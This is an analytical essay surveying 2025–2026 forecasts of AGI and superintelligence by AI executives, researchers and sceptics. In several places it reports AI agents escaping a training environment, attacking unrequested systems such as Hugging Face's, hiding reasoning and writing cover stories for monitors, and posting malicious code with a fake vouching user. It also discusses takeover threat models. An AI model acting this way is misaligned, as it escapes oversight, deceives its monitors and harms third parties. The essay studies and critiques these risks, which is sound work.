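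Altman's main reason was that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us". He thought the scientific insights behind models such as GPT-4 and o3 would carry AI very far, but he didn't argue this in detail. Sutskever believes almost the opposite, that a basic principle of learning is still missing.

His other reason was that AI was already helping people build better AI, a feedback loop he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because AI was not yet rewriting itself. Scientists were telling OpenAI that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he thought AI researchers might eventually do a decade's work in a year or even a month. The productivity figure is weak evidence, because people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them.

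In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing things people cannot. Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. Taken literally, though, this is a low bar, because in 2020 AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could already do something no person could.

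The next month Altman said OpenAI had an "internal goal" of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). This is close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher (SAR), although Altman didn't say how good OpenAI's had to be. A goal is different from a forecast, since a company might sensibly aim for March 2028 even if it thought it had only a 30% chance of succeeding.

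#### AGI and the singularity

Altman has come to expect AGI sooner. Early in 2025 he told Bloomberg that it would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's term in January 2029, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. By August 2026 he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year. Lockwood, who collects such forecasts on a personal website, quotes this from a *TIME* interview. In the same article, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI, and Greg Brockman said people might look back on this as the moment it was created. A month later Brockman said that AGI was already here.

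That brings Altman's date forward by about two years, but outsiders will find it hard to check, because the system would be inside OpenAI and Altman would decide whether it qualified. In 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term", and the way OpenAI's leaders have used it since supports that view.

The term "singularity" is no clearer. It usually means a point at which AI starts improving so fast that people can no longer follow or control it. Fortune (2026) reported Altman saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." But in an interview released on December 6, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*), which would mean it hadn't begun. He gave no date in the second interview, and said he couldn't make a confident prediction even about 2029. He did expect AI to end the common cold,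 and thought future models might design nanobots or a space elevator.

#### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should give people more power over their own lives, which they saw as a reason both to keep building it and to restrict it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

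OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. The score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, and OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". But it's an odd way to compare AI with people. Language models surpassed humans at guessing the next word years ago, long before they surpassed them at much else. Reinforcement learning can also make a model far more capable without making it any better at predicting text.

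Altman and Brockman said that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they did not say where it should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In September, OpenAI had also temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models when one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously than the proposal is, because it delayed the company's work.

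In the December interview, Altman said he was not very confident that "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) would go well for people. He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, and said this was hard to accept for someone who naturally favours faster technology.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is its chief executive. He avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" and predicts what he calls "powerful AI". Unlike Altman, he has explained at some length what he means.

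In January 2026, Amodei repeated the definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can do anything a person could do remotely, and do it better than the most capable humans. It can work alone for days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

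One copy would be roughly what the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). All the copies together might be a superintelligence, even by DeepMind's strict standard of beating tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to work on a problem. Fifty thousand experts would do 500,000 years of work in that time, while a million copies running at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in a single year. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots and would still have to wait for experiments. Even so, Amodei may be forecasting something closer to superintelligence than his modest term suggests.

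| When | What Amodei expected | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 |
| January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | Possibly 2027 or early 2028, with a "very strong chance" in the next few years |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | Likely if AI keeps improving at its current rate for another year or two, so mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

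The first two rows come from Lockwood's collection. On stage in Davos in January 2025, Amodei left out the "most likely" and said such systems would exist by 2026 or 2027, Gizmodo reported.

In the 17 months between January 2025 and June 2026, the near end of his range moved 17 months later, from the start of 2026 to the middle of 2027. Musk's dates have slipped in the same way. The far end moved by only about six months. Part of the change may be due to the higher bar, since being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner is harder than being smarter than almost all humans. The 2025 forecast could also still come true, since its range runs to the end of 2027.

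#### His argument from the trend

Amodei bases his forecast on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as companies train them with more computing power and on more tasks. He and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern. He says that every few months the public switches between believing that AI has stalled and getting excited about a breakthrough, but that the underlying improvement has been smooth. If that improvement continues, he writes, AI will be better than people at practically everything within a few years at most.

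That near-certainty depends on the trend continuing, which Amodei says is not certain. In a footnote, he adds that some uncertainty remains about whether AI will surpass people across the board. His overall estimate is therefore the weaker one in the table, a very strong chance in the next few years and only a "decent chance" within one or two.

The argument also has a gap, because it relies on smooth improvement in "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" to support a conclusion about everything. If Sutskever is right that companies train models towards the tests, the measured skills could reach expert level while others lagged behind. Amodei would presumably reply that the gains have shown up in practice too. He says some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI.

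Another of his footnotes gives a rough idea of how far AI had to go. METR, a group that tests AI models, had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50% reliability. Going from four hours to a 40-hour week takes only a little more than three doublings. But powerful AI must sometimes work for several weeks, and nobody would call an employee who failed half the time smart. Models have improved a great deal since January 2026 and have certainly met the part of the definition about unsolved theorems.

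Amodei also expects a delay between powerful AI and its effects. He thinks AI could become more capable than everyone in one or two years but take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs. Seeing little change at work in 2028 would therefore not be enough to show that he was wrong.

#### The training delay

Amodei repeated the forecast in June 2026, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely "if these scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer." By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He wanted companies to slow down, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

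Amodei had also been alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. This would not require anything close to superintelligence.

On November 30 he announced that Anthropic was acting on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people want). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)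 quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Accepting that loss is better evidence of what Amodei believes than another essay would be. It fits his short timeline, since a chief executive who expected powerful AI in 2040 would have little reason to hurry alignment work now. But the delay is also good publicity for a company that markets itself on safety, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

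The training delay will hardly change when powerful AI arrives. The AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

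### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used to be the cautious one. In 2025 he expected AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, according to Lockwood. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, so between late 2028 and late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Kanchwala.

His dates have moved in the opposite direction from Musk's. He has less need than Altman or Amodei to impress investors, because Google funds DeepMind from a profitable business, but he still has to compete for researchers and for a share of Google's budget. He didn't give a probability, so it's hard to tell how much his view has changed. If he went from "probably 2032" to "possibly 2029", for example, it changed much less than the two ranges suggest.

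Hassabis's definition of AGI covers the full range of human cognition, so it is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI. In Hassabis's Einstein Test, researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and realised that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so the model would have the main ingredients of general relativity. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explains the difference, which would give researchers a quick way to check the model's equations. The model couldn't have learned the answer from its training data, provided that no later text had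 slipped in.

Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's companies use for training, so a model could fail because it had too little to learn from, even if the same design would excel with more. A pass would therefore be much more informative than a failure. But a model could have Einstein's talent for theory and be unable to plan a wedding, so even a pass would show only one of the abilities in Hassabis's definition.

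### Alexandr Wang, Mark Zuckerberg and Mustafa Suleyman

Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, came to Meta in 2025 from Scale AI, a data-labelling company he had founded. In November 2026 he wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. According to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he meant AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field. He didn't say when it would arrive.

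Wang was responding to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A researcher at Anthropic had just proved it with the help of Claude. Wang considers this the greatest intellectual feat in history, and The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) quotes his reasoning at length. He argues that AI research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it and will become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". He thinks the same is true of most other fields, and that the remaining obstacles are practical, such as specialised knowledge, infrastructure and the time that experiments take.

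The proof is strong evidence that AI can now reason at the highest level, and it came from one of Meta's rivals, so Wang was not advertising his own product. But he treats intellectual difficulty as a single scale, on which anyone who can do the hardest thing can do everything below it. The Riemann hypothesis was a precise question, and mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check an answer. An AI researcher has to decide which question to ask, and may need weeks of expensive computing to find out whether an idea works. Hassabis's test is closer to AI research, because nobody in 1911 had written down the problem that general relativity solves.

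Wang's example also counts against a quick arrival. He says that when models began to ace the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, their raw reasoning already exceeded what most coding, engineering and business tasks require. Models were acing the AIME in 2025, but they did not take over most of those jobs within a year. The practical obstacles evidently matter a great deal, and Wang doesn't estimate how long they will last.

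The News International presents "ASI is inevitable" as Wang's own view. The Express Tribune, using a report by the Anadolu news agency, says he was criticising people in the industry who think superintelligence is inevitable and safety is the only problem left. The Express Tribune's version is more likely to be right, because the quotation continues with a "but" and Wang then asks companies to act differently.

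Zuckerberg, Wang's boss, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight", but he didn't give a date either. Meta has spent billions of dollars on it, so he presumably believes it is worth pursuing, but a company might spend that much even if its leaders thought success was unlikely or decades away.

Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now heads Microsoft's AI division, has a less clear position. Gizmodo calls him a non-believer who described the pursuit of superintelligence as "absurd". That can't be his whole view, because in November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. The word may come from a remark about research on conscious machines, which he does consider absurd. He wants what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and serve people. He said he could see a path to superintelligence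 in medicine within two to three years. A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis would be extremely valuable, but like the chess computer Deep Blue, it would not be a general superintelligence.

### The dates side by side

| Speaker | When | Threshold | Target date | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", so about 2030–2038 | None ("possible") |
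| Altman | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal | None |
| Altman | August 2026 | A system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | None |
| Altman | December 2026 | The singularity | None | None |
| Brockman | September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already here | None |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | The next few years | None ("very strong chance") |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold | None ("likely") |
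| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, the full range of human cognition | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Superintelligence | None | None |
| Wang | November 2026 | Superintelligence | None | None |
| Suleyman | November 2025 | Superintelligence in medicine only | Late 2027 to late 2028 | None |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A human-like learner that becomes superhuman | 2030–2045 | None |
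| Legg | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| Musk | January 2026 | Smarter than all humans combined | 2030 or 2031 | None |

These leaders' predictions are most alike on the automation of AI research. Altman aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Wang also expects this but gives no date.

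Amodei's and Hassabis's predicted dates for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at a high level are about a year apart. Their definitions differ enough to explain the gap, since Hassabis requires the full breadth of human ability and Amodei requires excellence in most relevant fields. Altman's date of 2026 is earlier than both, perhaps only because he would call a weaker system AGI.

The earliest date in the table for general superintelligence is 2030, which is the shortest reading of Altman's "few thousand days", the early end of Sutskever's range and the earlier of Musk's two years. Headlines about these people predicting superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 are therefore usually based on forecasts of less capable AI. Amodei is the main exception, because his "country of geniuses" might count as superintelligence.

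Altman, Amodei and Wang also agree that unlimited recursive self-improvement would be dangerous, and Altman and Amodei want rules to prevent it. None of the three has said whether his dates allow for such rules. If governments or companies adopted them, superintelligence could arrive much later than the technology would permit, and the forecasts would then be too early.

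## What do current and former laboratory researchers say?

Most laboratory researchers who spoke out in 2026 warned that superintelligence would be dangerous but didn't say when it would arrive. The main exception is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. In November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. Musk sounded more certain in January, when he predicted AI smarter than any one human by 2027 at the latest, but that milestone is vaguer and probably easier to reach than superintelligence.

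### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on November 24, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Recent advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had shocked researchers, and the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring it. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

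None of this is a forecast of superintelligence. Mills writes that the internal models have yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, a standard close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. So Mills's story is some evidence that neither company was hiding a superintelligence in November 2026.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that its employees were worried. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

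Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same story, so there is almost certainly a serious argument inside both companies. But anonymous sources can't show how common a view is. "Many employees" could mean 50 people or 2,000, and some of the sources didn't work at either company. Readers also can't tell which sources had used the models and which had only heard about them from a colleague.

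Anthropic had already confirmed part of the story. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered a company report on an unreleased model that staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. It also gave a more mundane reason for keeping the model private, saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. The gap between private and public models may have grown since then. The Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased research version.

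### Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, not fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

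On timing, Coxon said only that models would "soon" be superhuman systems that could hack anything and transform any field overnight. He also said that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The conservative site Townhall turned this into the headline *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026), which makes a belief Coxon attributed to others look like his own forecast.

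Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have such a plan.

We can infer little from Hubinger's 10% estimate about when he expects superintelligence. The chance that AI kills everyone within ten years is the chance that AI capable of doing so arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance that it then does. He could reach 10% by thinking such AI is 90% likely to arrive and has an 11% chance of killing everyone, or that it is 20% likely to arrive and has a 50% chance. The estimate implies only that he puts the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and such AI might not have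 to be a superintelligence.

David Robinson complained that OpenAI was careless. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he announced that he had quit and called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026)). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being near, since the failures he describes, such as the attack on Hugging Face, have already happened.

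### Paul Christiano

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. After leaving OpenAI he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on November 9–11, 2026, and five days later Patel published a long interview with him, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

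His forecasts cover two events and several periods, and some of them depend on how fast companies move.

| Where | Event | Chance | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lecture | AI takeover | "High risk" | Three years | None |
| First lecture | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | Development continues as rapidly as possible |
| First lecture | AI takeover | "Meaningful risk" | 6–12 months | None |
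| Interview | AI takeover | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | One year | None |
| Interview | AI takeover | Significantly more than 10% | One year | Developers go full speed ahead |
| Interview | Superintelligence | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" | One year | No slowdown |

He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone trying to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He seems to use "superintelligence" to mean AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which is close to the usual definition.

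Only the last row forecasts when superintelligence will arrive, but the rows can be combined. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in a year at full speed at well over 10%, and the chance of superintelligence at one in three. If a takeover needs superintelligence, these estimates imply that he thinks a superintelligence built that fast would have a well over 30% chance of taking over within the same year.

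#### His reasoning

Christiano bases his argument for the short timeline on recursive self-improvement, since AI is doing more and more of the work of AI research. He thinks this could cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't claim to know that it will. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he says an intelligence explosion is plausible enough that it should be an urgent priority to find out whether AI able to overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away.

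*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his mind because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. The mathematics is impressive, but it has the same weakness as evidence here as in Wang's argument, because a proof is easy to check and most research isn't. The METR report bears more directly on automated AI research.

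In 2023 Christiano gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He now gives more than twice the earlier odds for a deadline about two years sooner, which is a large change even if the two forecasts use somewhat different thresholds. He also spent years being less alarmed about timing than many of his colleagues, so his shift is better evidence than a similar warning from someone who has always expected superintelligence soon.

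Most of his case for danger could be right even if he is wrong about the next year. In the later lectures, he argued that an AI resisting control could recruit human allies and spread confusion about who was to blame, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). He also described a UK AI Security Institute test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public project, then invented a fake user to vouch for it. He told Patel that no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

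Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, he argues, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead. He thinks better security would take at least months, perhaps six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view.

#### What the summaries leave out

Wells's *Driverless* (2026) transcribes the start of the first lecture carefully, but its subheading is "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano made the weaker claim that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. The most likely cause of death can still be improbable, just as heart disease is the leading cause of death in the United States but accounts for only about one death in five. He also said that "much of the risk is further out" than the next year, which most of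 the coverage does not make clear.

Other summaries leave out the probability or the deadline. In one post, Mowshowitz mentions a "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months" but omits the 10% probability. In another, he mentions a 50% chance of disaster at full speed but omits the three-year deadline. Constantin's "about 10%" is closer but a little too exact, because Christiano was choosing between 10% and 1%, and someone who believed 5% might have given the same answer.

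EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) distinguishes the time periods, but describes the condition as laboratories failing to take "proactive steps", which suggests that ordinary safety work would be enough. Christiano's condition was that development continues as rapidly as possible.

According to the Defense One headline on Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" could mean a 33% chance or a 3% chance. The headline also doesn't identify who said they were wrong or what they changed their mind about.

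Christiano's own version is one of the better forecasts by anyone with inside experience, because it specifies an event, a deadline and a probability. Its weak point is that it applies only if development doesn't slow down. Two weeks after the interview, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, and if superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, people will argue over whether the delay counted as slowing down.

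### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, supervised Sutskever's doctorate and worked with him on AlexNet. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

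Hinton changed his view in 2023 partly because of how much language models could do and partly because of a comparison with the brain. The models knew far more than any person despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections, so he suspected that they had a better way of learning. He was also struck that identical copies of a model can pool what they learn, a point Patel later raised with Sutskever. Sutskever came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that people learn better than models. Both observations can be true, because Hinton was impressed by how much a model can store in each connection and Sutskever by how little data a person needs.

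In August 2025 Hinton again called 5 to 20 years a reasonable bet, this time for AGI. He had given the same range two years earlier, so his window had slipped slightly, from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, though he still described AI as much closer than he once believed. His best-known figure from this period, which he gave to the BBC in December 2024, is a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades. That is an estimate of danger, not of when AGI will arrive.

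In Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). This suggests he has moved his forecast earlier again, but he gave no year or probability. Most of his remarks were about control, and he compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

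### Do staff disagree with their executives?

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared their bosses would choose profit over safety. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote nearly the opposite in a September post: "The more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

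Both could be right if executives are as worried as their staff but do less about it than the staff want. Some public evidence supports this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and that he favoured slowing down. Two days later OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its strongest released model.

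Current and former staff show less sign of disagreement about dates. Amodei expects powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028 if current trends hold. Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, expects superintelligence in 2027, while Christiano thinks superintelligence will more likely than not take longer than a year. The forecasts of former staff therefore don't all fall on one side of Amodei's.

### Who stays silent?

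People who speak out are probably more worried than their colleagues. An employee who thinks superintelligence is far off has little reason to contact a reporter, and someone who quits because progress seems slow is unlikely to get much attention for saying so. Coxon's posts, by contrast, reached more than 100 million people overnight.

This can make a company's staff seem far more alarmed than they are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has 2,000 employees and 200 of them are alarmed. If one in 10 of the alarmed employees and one in 450 of the others talk to a reporter, the reporter hears from 20 alarmed people and 4 calm ones. About 83% of the sources are alarmed, compared with 10% of the staff.

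Dramatic resignations are also not new. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described an earlier wave in February, which included an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. Some researchers quit with a warning every year, so one more resignation gives outsiders little evidence about whether superintelligence is closer.

But employees who stay silent may still be worried. Besides confidentiality rules, many have to consider their shares, which have become very valuable or may soon, with Anthropic going public in November and OpenAI preparing to. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the facts of that case, it would make a nervous colleague hesitate to call a journalist. Some worried people also stay because they think they can do more good inside, as Hubinger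 apparently does.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development. The letter is the nearest thing to a count of the quieter staff, and it has about fifty times as many signatories as the number of people Axios spoke to. It suggests that concern about automated research goes well beyond a few departing employees. It doesn't show that the signatories expect superintelligence by any particular date, because someone who gave it a 10% chance by 2030 could sensibly want a way to slow development.

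## Who thinks superintelligence is further off, and why?

Most serious doubters now accept that AI is improving very fast. They doubt that AI able to do AI research will soon beat human experts at everything else, or that the world will change as quickly as the technology does. Few of them say when they expect superintelligence.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, calls this position "responsible" scepticism and is broadly sympathetic to it. He admits that none of its arguments is decisive, and thinks they show at most that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, not direction. One of his reasons for scepticism is that crazy things rarely happen, so a prediction of the fastest change in history needs very strong evidence. That is a good reason to start with a low probability, but it doesn't settle how far to raise it after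 a year in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### What the doubters expect

Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI, gives the clearest numbers. In a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If Erdil's two figures describe roughly the same event, he gives it about ten percentage points a year until the end of 2028 and fewer than three a year from then until 2040. This would make sense if he thinks AI research will either set off an intelligence explosion soon or hit obstacles that take a long time to clear.

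In 2025 Erdil and his co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, gave an interview titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Erdil now seems to expect AGI much sooner, though the title is only a rough guide to his median forecast at the time. Some of his predictions are easy to check, such as that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

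Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear because AI advances gradually in many separate fields, but he gave no date (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blames the recent incidents with runaway agents on "leaky" test environments. Someone could agree with that claim about danger and still expect superintelligence in 2028.

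In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He repeated the prediction for 2027 in Dubai in December 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he says it isn't true yet that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually". His forecast for 2026 may be hard to judge if Altman announces an internal AGI by the end of the year.

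Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away. Mowshowitz discusses this forecast at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Karpathy made the forecast before nearly all of the breakthroughs of 2026.

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the question of when superintelligence will arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use it as if it did. If so, it makes little sense to ask when a "super" version will arrive. Executives do use "AGI" loosely, so her criticism of the terminology has some merit. But forecasters can avoid these terms and ask something answerable, such as whether one system will outperform the best lawyers, chemists and programmers by 2030.

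A third group thinks the date matters less than people suppose. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep rising quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly, than on what AI can do.

### Is something essential missing?

People get better at a new job every week, but today's models mostly don't. Patel (2025) complained about this in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, after spending more than a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools to help produce his podcast. He thought big companies were slow to adopt AI because it was hard to get humanlike work out of models that lacked continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job), while many people blamed stodgy managers.

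Karpathy made a similar complaint, and Sutskever's criticism of how models generalise is closely related. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. He objected that they learn to imitate what people write, whereas animals and people learn from the results of their own actions.

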